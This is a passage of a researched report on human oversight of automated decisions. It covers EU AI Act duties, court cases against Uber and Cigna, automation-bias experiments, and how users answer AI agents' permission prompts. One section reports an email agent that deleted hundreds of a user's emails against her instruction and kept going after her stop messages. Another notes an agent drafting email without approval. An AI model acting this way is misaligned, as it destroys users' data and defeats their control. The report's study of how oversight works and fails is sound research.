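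Planting errors is a better way to measure how well a reviewer catches mistakes. The organisation adds decisions it knows to be wrong to her queue and counts how many she catches, a practice the Global Privacy Assembly calls "secret shopping". If she catches three of 20 wrongful refusals, the organisation learns how often she misses such errors, which her override rate could not show. The EDPS adds that these tests must not affect real people, so someone has to remove the planted cases before letters about them go out to customers.

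The EDPS also recommends that a second reviewer, working independently of the first, check high-stakes decisions. Both authorities insist that no reviewer can make up for a bad system. The EDPS holds that an organisation should not yet use a system that needs frequent human correction to avoid harm.

### Building systems that people can oversee

Most of these conditions depend on the organisation that employs the reviewer. A bank can train its loan officers and lighten their workload, but it cannot show them the reasons for a score if the supplier's software does not produce any. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 therefore places duties on the provider, the company that develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market.

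The article covers two groups of "high-risk" systems. The first is systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the act, including recruitment, credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, so it would include the model that raised Maya's price. The second is AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

The official text, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The person in charge must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. She must be able to disregard or reverse an output, and to halt the system safely with a "stop" button or something similar. The provider must also enable her to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency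 to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

Article 14 applies more widely than Article 22 of the GDPR in one respect, because it covers systems that only advise a human. A lender cannot avoid it by having an officer make the final decision. But it also requires less, since a human does not generally have to approve each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. That requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

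Under the act, human oversight supplements other safeguards. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) places Article 14 beside separate requirements on risk management, data governance, accuracy and cybersecurity. Oversight is meant particularly for the risks that remain after a provider has met those other requirements.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the act's focus on suppliers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For the loan officer with 200 applications a day, the supplier can put a warning about over-reliance on her screen, but her bank sets the quota. Another article of the act requires the bank to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them, but leaves open how much time counts as support.

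These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. This regulation is separate from the proposed changes to the GDPR. According to its preamble, the date moved because of delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities, and because keeping the original date would have raised costs too much. The point about standards has some merit, since a provider would struggle to prove that its stop button meets an unfinished standard.

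The delay may last much longer for some systems. If a provider lawfully puts one unit of a model on the market before the relevant date, it can keep supplying that type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. An insurer that buys its pricing software in 2027 may therefore get a system that its provider did not have to design for human oversight. The regulation also softened companies' general duty on AI literacy, from ensuring that their staff understand AI sufficiently to taking measures to support that understanding.

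### The Uber and Ola drivers

Courts have had to decide whether a human review was real. Four drivers challenged Uber in Amsterdam after it closed their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said that its software only raised the suspicion, and that a specialised team then investigated and two employees had to agree before it closed an account. The district court accepted this and found "meaningful human intervention", as the Dutch law firm De Clercq reports.

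On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed about three of the four drivers. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. It therefore treated the decisions as solely automated. Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before closing the account, and the court found it plausible that a human had really intervened in that case.

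As described, Uber's procedure compares well with the conditions above. The team had specialist knowledge, its protocols required it to look beyond the software's findings, and it could decline to close an account. Uber also had a second reviewer, which the EDPS would later recommend. But it lacked proof that any of this happened in the three cases. A written note from each employee recording what they checked and why they agreed with the software might have changed the result.

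The court may have given the interview too much weight. An employee can hold an interview after making up her mind, and a careful investigator might clear a driver from trip records alone. But an interview leaves evidence that an outsider can check and gives the driver a chance to supply a missing fact, and the court had little other evidence to consider.

The judgment against Ola, another ride-hailing company, came on the same day and was about access to information. The drivers had asked for a "fraud probability score", an earnings profile and details of how Ola allocated journeys, among other things, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. In the Uber and Ola cases, the court recognised drivers' right to meaningful information about the logic of such systems, according to IViR's *Platform worker rights after the Amsterdam Court's Uber & Ola rulings*. Without this information, a driver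 can hardly check a company's claim that its staff made the decision.

Uber was slow to comply, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). The Dutch regulator's fine of August 2026 has revived the same dispute about human review. Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (2026) reports Uber's reply that it never automated permanent deactivations. If Uber maintains this on appeal, it will need better evidence of what its employees did than it produced in 2023.

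### Cigna's doctors

In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported how the US health insurer Cigna rejected certain claims. Software compared the code for a test or treatment with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. If the two did not match, the claim went to a company doctor, who could sign off refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

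That comes to about 100 hours for all 300,000 claims. Some claims may have received more attention than others, but even if the doctors had spent all of those hours on one claim in ten, they would have had 12 seconds for each of them.

The doctors had medical knowledge and formal authority, which are two of California's three conditions. They could not have met the third, which is to analyse the claim together with the patient's history, because they spent a second on each claim and did not open the file. Under the European guidelines this would be a clear example of a token gesture. The software in effect made the decisions, even though a doctor signed off each refusal beforehand, which looks like the strictest form of oversight.

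Cigna replied that the process sped up payment for common, relatively cheap procedures, and that it denied nobody care because the review took place after treatment. It also said that the tool only matched codes and didn't use AI. That makes little difference to the quality of the review, because the doctor hasn't read the file either way. The rest of the reply is more persuasive. Checking whether two codes match takes no medical judgement, and a company could reasonably automate it if it told patients it was doing so and gave them an easy way to appeal. But many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, and the doctors' signatures made automated refusals look like medical decisions.

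Patients could appeal, but ProPublica reported that Cigna expected only about 5% of them to do so. Many of the bills were for a few hundred dollars, a painful amount but perhaps too little to justify weeks of correspondence. Reviewing refusals only after a complaint would therefore have left most wrongful ones in place.

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023, and in March 2025 the judge allowed part of the case to continue. Since January 2025, a California law has required a licensed physician or other qualified health professional to decide whether care is medically necessary when a health insurer uses AI or similar software, and to consider the patient's own medical history. The law sets no minimum time for this review.

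## Whether human reviewers catch machine errors

Cigna's doctors could not catch errors because they never opened the files. Reviewers with the time, information and authority that regulators ask for would have a chance of catching them, but Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that they would probably fail too, and that laws which depend on them can make things worse.

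### Green's argument

Green examined 41 documents on human oversight of government algorithms, including laws, bills, official guidance and manuals. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, as Article 22 does. Another 14 emphasise that officials may depart from the software's advice, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement. By oversight he means a person's judgement at the moment the software produces a particular result, so he is not discussing supervisors who monitor thousands of decisions at once. His argument runs roughly as follows:

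1. Governments let agencies use algorithms that may be inaccurate, biased or inflexible, on condition that a person oversees the decisions and corrects them where necessary.
2. People cannot reliably make those corrections.
3. The condition therefore leaves most of the harm in place, while officials and the public come to believe that the system is safe.
4. When something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame the person whose job was to prevent it.

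He concludes that lawmakers should stop treating human oversight as the thing that makes a risky algorithm acceptable.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied well-known accidents involving automated systems and found that people may blame an operator who had little control over what the system did. Elish calls this a moral crumple zone because the nearest human absorbs the blame and so protects the system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside.

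Green describes the case of a Black man whom Detroit police arrested because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the software and the police chief blamed the officers, whose investigative work the chief called "sloppy". The chief has admitted that the system is wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated more thoroughly, but he holds the chief and the suppliers more responsible because they chose to use the system.

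Green thinks blame would shift in this way even if reviewers were good at their job. The claim about false security, however, depends on whether reviewers miss the errors, which experiments can test.

### Choosing between job and loan applicants

In a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources or banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

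About a third of the participants chose without help, and the others saw grades from one of two AI models. The "generic" model favoured men and, less strongly, Germans, while the "fair" one ignored gender and nationality. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the fair model and the generic one equally often, and didn't follow either very much. If oversight worked as lawmakers hope, they would have followed the fair model more often. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the AI's suggestions.

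The advice still changed who was chosen. Professionals who worked alone favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair model and turned into discrimination against women with the generic model. Neither model removed the bias over nationality. Gaudeul and colleagues describe the professionals' behaviour as algorithm aversion, an unwillingness to follow software even when its advice is good. This supports Green in an unexpected way, because the reviewers were quite willing to disagree with the machine but resisted the discriminatory model no better than the fair one.

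Participants in the experiment saw only six characteristics and a grade. They had no CV to read and nobody to question, so they had few ways to discover that the model had misjudged a particular person.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, supplied the CVs. At the University of Washington, they had 528 people, recruited online in the US, screen applicants for 16 occupations. In each round a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two of the four qualified candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, with equally strong work histories. The fifth was plainly unsuitable. Because participants had to pick three, they had to favour one group, and the researchers varied which group the simulated AI recommended. These are the results for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner:

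| AI recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | Equal treatment | 49% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

When the AI was moderately biased, people reproduced its preferences almost exactly. When the bias was severe, they resisted it by only about ten percentage points. Even participants who rated the AI's recommendations as low quality shifted by about 45 points when it recommended only non-white candidates for high-status jobs.

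It is less clear that any of them made a mistake. The candidates were equally good, so following the recommendation was a reasonable way to break the tie in any one round. The discrimination appears only across many rounds, where a supervisor could find it quickly by comparing interview rates by race. The study is strong evidence against relying on case-by-case review to remove bias, but it provides little evidence about supervising many decisions together, which Green's definition leaves out.

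The American participants followed the AI closely, while the European professionals barely followed it. The Europeans had relevant jobs and money at stake, and they had written down their own preferences before they saw any advice. The Americans had a time limit and no obvious reason to prefer one good CV to another. Any of these differences might explain the gap, so it is risky to use either study alone to predict how an insurer's underwriters would behave.

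### Automation bias

The Americans' behaviour resembles automation bias, the over-trust in machines that overseers should be aware of under the AI Act. A reviewer with this bias may follow wrong advice, or may miss a problem because the machine did not flag it.

Reviewers' mistakes are easier to measure in medicine than in hiring, because the researchers know the right answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less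 affected, but they still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

The effect was smaller among doctors using a language model. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, which compared doctors who received some wrong advice with doctors who received error-free advice. All had training in AI and could consult the model or ignore it. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, the group with error-free advice scored 84.9%, and wrong advice lowered scores by about 14 percentage points.

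Reviewers may not notice when AI makes their judgments worse. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using AI. Accuracy improved for 65 of them and got worse for 26. Both groups reported more influence from the AI than the remaining students did, but they could not reliably tell whether it had helped or hurt. A company that asks reviewers whether they feel free to disagree with the software will therefore learn very little about whether they disagree when they should.

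Some studies found less evidence of over-reliance. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US military academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task in which they could change their answer after seeing advice. The measured rate of switching to a wrong answer was at most 9% in either group. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, looked for signs that doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments. Their notes were statistically indistinguishable from those of doctors who had not used it. This suggests that the doctors weren't copying, but it doesn't show what they would have done with a wrong assessment.

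Evidence from government offices is mixed too. Green reports that London police judged live facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often depart from the scores that predict whether a defendant is dangerous or will fail to appear in court, typically by detaining people whose scores favor release. A judge may have good reasons for that in a particular case. Green also cites findings that judges often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score, which is harder to defend.

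The best field evidence that reviewers do catch machine errors comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score when deciding which reports of child neglect to investigate. An evaluation found that they overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Green mentions this finding but gives it little weight against the other studies. It deserves more, because the staff were doing their normal work and could compare the score with what the caller had reported.

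### When review makes decisions worse

A reviewer can also do damage by overruling a machine that was right. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 300 results from over 100 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone. The loss was fairly small, at about 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g = −0.23). The combination did better than people alone when people were better than the AI at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

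Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, uses a pipeline of AI agents to find and analyse new experiments on generative AI. It reports results from 420 papers as of October 2026. People with AI did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments and shrinks to −0.20 without outliers. Still, the loss has persisted with newer technology, so better models have not by themselves made people better at working with them.

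These experiments include creative work and other tasks that have little to do with oversight, and an average can hide a rare, serious error that a human prevented. But simple arithmetic shows why the pattern should worry anyone who relies on reviewers. Suppose a machine is wrong in a fraction *e* of cases. The reviewer corrects a fraction *c* of its errors, and wrongly overturns a fraction *f* of its correct decisions. Review reduces the total number of errors only if

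*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

With the radiologists' error rate of 12 in 40, a reviewer who catches half the errors reduces the total number of errors as long as she wrongly overturns fewer than about 21% of the correct results. If a model makes only five mistakes in 10,000 decisions, a reviewer who catches all five still adds more errors than she removes if she wrongly overturns more than about one correct decision in 2,000. Few people are consistent enough to stay below that rate.

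Reviewers also find it hard to stay alert for rare errors. If five in 10,000 outputs are wrong, a loan officer who reviews 200 applications a day would encounter an error about once every two working weeks. By then she has good reason to expect the next output to be correct.

The inequality gives all errors equal weight, but some often do more harm than others. Wrongly refusing Maya's insurance could harm her far more than wrongly accepting her would harm the insurer. An insurer could therefore have its underwriters check only refusals and large price rises, where a mistake harms the customer most.

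### What improves review

Asking a reviewer to decide before she sees the machine's answer is among the more promising changes. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) lists it among the measures that reduce over-reliance, and Green cites evidence for it. This makes sense, because a doctor who has already written down a diagnosis has something to compare with the AI's. But she has to do the whole task herself, which removes much of the time saved by using AI.

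Explanations are less dependable, although many regulators want reviewers to have them. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients. When the software's recommendation was wrong and came with a simple explanation, the clinicians' choices became significantly less accurate. A plausible reason can make a bad recommendation more convincing. Green cites similar results, including one in which people who could see how a model worked became worse at noticing its mistakes.

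On the other hand, *AutoAnalysis* finds that AI improved human performance more when it gave an explanation. The two findings are compatible because anything that makes people trust a usually correct AI more will raise their average score, even if they also accept more of its errors. Oversight is mostly about catching those errors, so the average score is the wrong measure of it.

*Trusting the Tool* adds that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. Maya's underwriter can check "This price reflects an inherited risk, based on the sister's illness" in a minute, but she can't check a list of 40 weighted variables that quickly, however accurate it is.

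Correcting the machine also needs to be easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. Some agencies, such as Allegheny County, require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for every override. This may discourage careless overrides, but it also makes agreeing with the machine faster than correcting it. Asking reviewers for a short reason for either decision would avoid that.

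More time probably helps only up to a point. The EDPS cites aviation research suggesting that automation bias can get worse when decisions are urgent. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on automation bias in pathology, finds the wider evidence ambiguous and suggests that the effect depends on the task. Cigna's 1.2 seconds is too little time for any reviewer, but doubling an already generous allowance would not necessarily double the number of errors caught.

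Training has had modest results. Green cites research showing that it can reduce automation bias but cannot eliminate it, and the doctors in Pakistan made their mistakes despite having had some training. Wilson and colleagues had half their participants first take an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. Employers use similar tests in training against unconscious bias. Preferences for candidates who did not fit the stereotype rose by about 13%, but none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant, so the result is tentative but worth further study.

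Regulators recommend planting errors, and the case for doing so is stronger as a way to measure how well reviewers catch mistakes than as a way to help them catch more. The mammogram experiment was in effect such a test, and it revealed a weakness that nobody would have predicted from the radiologists' qualifications. Planting errors might also keep reviewers alert by making mistakes less rare. If a manager adds four wrong decisions to the loan officer's daily 200, the officer will see errors about 40 times as often as before. She may also become suspicious of correct decisions and start overturning them, so the manager should also plant difficult but correct decisions and count how many she wrongly overturns.

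A more fundamental change is to give the human a different job from the machine. *AutoAnalysis* finds better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this is a correlation and could reflect other features of those experiments. In decisions about people, the obvious job for the human is to judge the applicant's particular situation, which the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study thought they did better than software. An underwriter who only recalculates Maya's risk from the same form is doing what the model does best. If she telephones Maya and learns that her sister is adopted, she adds a fact that the model did not have.

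### Replies to Green

*Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) makes the most direct case for keeping human review. Levitina accepts that reviewers may be biased, poorly qualified or too trusting, and proposes that organisations assess them as rigorously as the software. The impact assessment that the GDPR requires would cover the reviewers' competence and performance, and the organisation would tell affected people how much of the decision a human had made. This treats the reviewer and the model as parts of one system, which seems right because an accurate model can still produce bad decisions once people adjust its results.

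Another reply is that Green expects too much from one person. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides oversight into layers. In its hiring example, one program transcribes interviews and a second evaluates the applicants. The main danger is that the transcription makes more mistakes with some people than others. A recruiter can ignore the evaluation and judge an applicant herself. Separate staff watch the whole system and can stop it, and a compliance team can also stop it and propose a fix.

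Green argues against proposals for better review by repeating Bainbridge's point about asking people to check a system that outperforms them. He also thinks that effective review would make it harder to oppose some systems that should not exist at all, such as facial recognition used by police. Better training would not resolve that objection, because it is about whether the government should use such systems at all.

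Elish's claim about blame is weaker in Europe than in the American cases Elish describes. Under the GDPR, the controller is responsible for the decision regardless of who reviewed it, and the Dutch regulator fined Uber rather than its staff. But an employer can still discipline a reviewer for missing an error that almost anyone would have missed, so the claim still holds within the organisation, even where the law rightly holds the controller responsible.

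Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight, not full automation. An agency would have to justify an algorithm before using it, first by showing that it is trustworthy and suits the decision. If the plan includes human reviewers, the agency would then have to show by experiment that they can do what the plan expects of them, testing laypeople in a laboratory and then the officials who would do the work. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report, and the agency would keep monitoring afterwards. Monitoring matters because people's behaviour changes over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study in which Kentucky judges adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and later drifted back to their old habits.

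The proposal presumes that oversight is ineffective until the agency shows otherwise. It allows less human involvement where a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, since reviewers might only add errors. Where a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide without the algorithm.

Green's rule is better than simply requiring a human reviewer. The experiments support it, because reviewers' performance varied so much between studies that an agency cannot know how well its own will do without testing them. Testing would be slow and expensive for a small organisation, and a laboratory test with frequent errors may overstate how well reviewers will do when errors are very rare. Green wrote the rule for governments, but the same reasoning would allow a regulator to ask a bank or an insurer for the same evidence.

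Most of the evidence concerns medical diagnosis, hiring, lending and criminal justice, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that the experiments mostly use artificial checking tasks. They also mostly test review before a decision takes effect. Green is also pessimistic about review after a complaint, because he thinks people are bad at judging an algorithm's output at any stage. Extending his view to complaints is doubtful, because people who complain often bring new facts, and complaints probably contain a far higher share of errors than decisions in general, which makes human review more likely to help.

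An AI agent's small decisions about data are even further from what researchers have tested. Maya needs no medical or financial expertise to judge whether a form should mention her sister's illness, and she might do it better than a radiologist checks a scan, because she knows her sister. But she would be reviewing her own agent's work in the middle of a chore she wanted to avoid, and if she missed the line about the illness, the harm would fall on her sister rather than on her.

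## How people answer an AI agent's requests for permission

Maya can delete the line about her sister's illness only if her agent stops before it submits the form. The usual way to make an agent stop is a permission prompt, where the user approves or refuses one action before the agent takes it. This makes the user the overseer, but she hasn't been trained or given time for the role, and she mostly wants the chore finished.

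### From a tool call to a prompt

A language model cannot open a mailbox by itself. It produces a tool call, a short structured message that names an operation, such as searching an inbox, and gives the details, such as the search words. Ordinary software around the model carries out the operation and returns the result. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, points out that software can sit between the model and the tool, and can apply the user's rules before anything happens. For Maya, the steps would be roughly these:

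1. The model produces a call to search her inbox for messages about her health.
2. The app compares the call with her settings. It runs the call if she has allowed that tool, rejects it if she has blocked the tool, and otherwise shows her a prompt.
3. If she approves, the messages enter the text that the model works from, which usually means that they go to the developer's servers.
4. The model produces its next call, perhaps to send the insurer's form, and the app checks that too.

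The prompt normally lets Maya approve once, approve always, or refuse. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explains in the guide to its browser agent that "Allow this action" approves a single action, while "Always allow actions on this site" lets the agent continue there without asking. If Maya chooses the second option, she also approves forms on that site that she hasn't seen yet.

A good permission prompt tells the user which data the agent wants to use and who will receive it. But when the agent asks to read her inbox, the prompt can't warn her that the search will turn up a clinic letter and an email from her sister, so she has to decide before she knows what the agent will find. She also has to trust the tool's description, and Yan notes that no central authority checks whether such descriptions are accurate.

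In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that the agents' settings did not always mean what a user would expect.

| Agent | How it handled permission | Problem for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | Under "Needs approval", it once created an email draft without asking |
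| Claude Cowork (works with files on a computer) | Asked for access, for example to a folder | The app offered no way to revoke access to a folder, and old sessions kept it |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Asked about every action that needed permission | No way to approve in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode (controls a remote browser) | No permission settings for that browser | It could open Gmail there without the permission it needed in chat mode |
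| Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) | Asked by default, with optional automated review | Automated review applied to all tools in a session or to none |

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that, for users on its Pro, Max and Team plans, most Claude apps would start new sessions with an automated check instead of a prompt for each action. These users will therefore see far fewer prompts unless they change the setting.

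### The deleted inbox

Telling an agent to ask first differs from having a permission prompt, as Summer Yue found out in February 2026. Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, works on making AI systems do what people intend. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to sort her email. After it had worked well for weeks on a small "toy" inbox, she pointed it at her real one and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she said so.

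The OpenClaw agent deleted hundreds of Yue's emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, which quotes her posts. She sent messages ordering it to stop, but it carried on (Krebs on Security, 2026). She could not stop it from her phone, so she had to run to the computer it was on, "like I was defusing a bomb", and shut down its processes there.

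Yue blamed the size of the inbox. A model can work from only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Tom's Hardware explains that the window holds both the conversation and all the data the agent handles, so the emails filled it up. The software then compressed the older contents to make room, a step called compaction, and Yue's instruction was lost in the process. This is probably right, but it is her own diagnosis. She had also tried to delete every instruction to "be proactive" from the agent's files, and wondered whether she had missed one.

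If she was right, the agent ignored her rule because the rule existed only as text that the model had to read and follow. No separate software held each deletion until she approved it, so nothing stopped the agent once the text was gone. The test on the toy inbox could not have revealed this problem, because that inbox was too small to trigger compaction. A check outside the model would have worked for an inbox of any size. The agent apologised afterwards and reported that it had saved her rule to its memory. That would make the rule more likely to survive, but the model would still have to read and follow it.

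Yue called it a "rookie mistake". Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, instead asked how developers can test such systems properly and warned against companies that blame "the algorithm" (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*). Yue's self-blame resembles what Elish found in accidents with automated systems, where the nearest human takes the blame. Yue did make a mistake, but the software also let an agent delete her email without giving her a reliable way to stop it remotely.

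### How often people approve

Even when software enforces a permission prompt, the outcome still depends on the user's answer. The best figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which for a long time asked by default before it ran commands or changed files. Users approved 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). By August the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

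If a user approves 93% of requests regardless of their content, a harmful request has a 93% chance of being approved. If the agent made ten harmful requests, she would have about a 52% chance of refusing at least one (1 − 0.93¹⁰), and only by luck. But the approval rate alone does not prove that users are this careless, just as a low override rate did not prove that the loan officer was. Planting a bad request and recording whether users refuse it would reveal more.

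Anthropic tested how 1,053 paid professional testers answered an AI agent's permission requests. The testers thought they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

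Anthropic published these results to justify making the automated check the default. The testers had none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than people at work. Testers who click quickly may also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, which would exaggerate the effect of fatigue. Still, the 86% pass rate for commands chosen to look dangerous is not far from the 93% that blind approval would give.

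Participants did better in Yan's study, in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The 34 who had to approve every action allowed 94% of the actions that the task required and 40% of those that went beyond it, so they were paying some attention. About a third let the agent read private messages, and the same share let it read recent bank transactions, but only a fifth let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

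Not all of these approvals were mistakes. Yan counted an action as overreach if the task had not called for it. That included telephoning the airport to confirm the flight, which 88% of this group allowed and many travellers would welcome. Reading private messages is harder to excuse, because the people who wrote them had no say. The session lasted about 11 minutes and included only 18 requests, so participants had little time to get tired.

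People give AI agents more freedom as they gain experience with them. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns (stretches of work before the agent stops) among new users to around 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The Decoder, a technology news site, interprets the same figures as showing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

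The reasons for interrupting partly support the sceptical reading. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, hanging or excessive (17%). These interruptions help get the work right, but they are weak evidence that anyone is watching what happens to personal data. An interruption may also come too late. Maya can't take back a diagnosis her agent has already sent, even though a programmer can often restore an earlier version of a file.

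There is less data from other developers. Gomes and McPeak, writing for the coding tool Cursor in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, say that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts, but they give no approval rate. With Cursor's automated reviewer, users are interrupted in only about 7% of chats.

### What software practitioners report

Usage data shows what people clicked but not why. Salerno, Gao and colleagues asked people for their reasons in *Let the Agent Do It?*, published in October 2026. They interviewed 18 software practitioners who used agents and built a survey from the recurring themes in the answers. Of the 115 survey respondents, 107 went on to the questions about permissions. The other eight had never noticed an agent asking for permission.

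About 48% of respondents said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve them by default. One in three admitted that they had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues think is probably an underestimate. One interviewee who read every request found it exhausting. Another complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the point of working faster. A third interviewee, who had three hours to deliver some work, read none of the requests.

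About 77% of respondents said they look more closely when an agent asks to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. Nearly all (98%) were more willing to grant read-only access.

That habit is sensible with code, since an agent that can only read a file can't break it, but it works badly with personal data. Once the agent reads Maya's clinic letter, the company that runs the model has already received it, and the agent can repeat the letter's contents in any form it later fills in. The practitioners seem to recognise this when the question names the data, because 62% said they would never grant access to sensitive data and 59% said the same of email or other personal information. But a prompt to "search messages" may look like another harmless request to read.

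Salerno and colleagues relied on self-reports from volunteers, many of them recruited through professional contacts and social media. These self-reports are questionable, because 73% of the survey respondents believed they fully understood what their agents did, yet 63% had doubted whether an agent was really doing what it claimed. Participants in Yan's experiment also reported a high degree of control, regardless of how much overreach they had let through.

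The study also warns developers not to treat repeated approvals as preferences, since users may approve requests because they are tired or facing a deadline. This is a problem for software that uses a person's earlier answers to predict which permissions she would grant, such as the system that Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*.

### Cookie banners and consent fatigue

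Websites ask for consent to cookies so often that many visitors now click whatever makes the banner go away. Sites show these banners because EU law requires consent before they store most cookies they don't strictly need, such as those that track people for advertising. Michael and Roesner expect frequent prompts from agents to cause the same kind of fatigue, which makes people more likely to ignore warnings or grant too many permissions. EU governments have tried to reduce the number of banners, and their October position on the Digital Omnibus includes a four-month wait before a site can ask again.

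Permission requests from agents are in some ways harder to handle than cookie banners. A visitor who refuses cookies can usually still load the page, but refusing an agent's request may stop the job she wants done. Cookie banners are also much the same everywhere, so one browser setting could answer most of them, while an agent's requests vary much more. Maya might happily let an agent read an old insurance policy and send the policy number to an insurer, but not want it to do the same with her sister's email.

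Agents have one advantage over websites: a website often earns money when the visitor says yes, while an agent's developer usually has less to gain from a particular answer. But the developer does gain from interrupting people less. Anthropic reports that business customers who use its automated check complete about 25% more code changes.

### Fewer and better prompts

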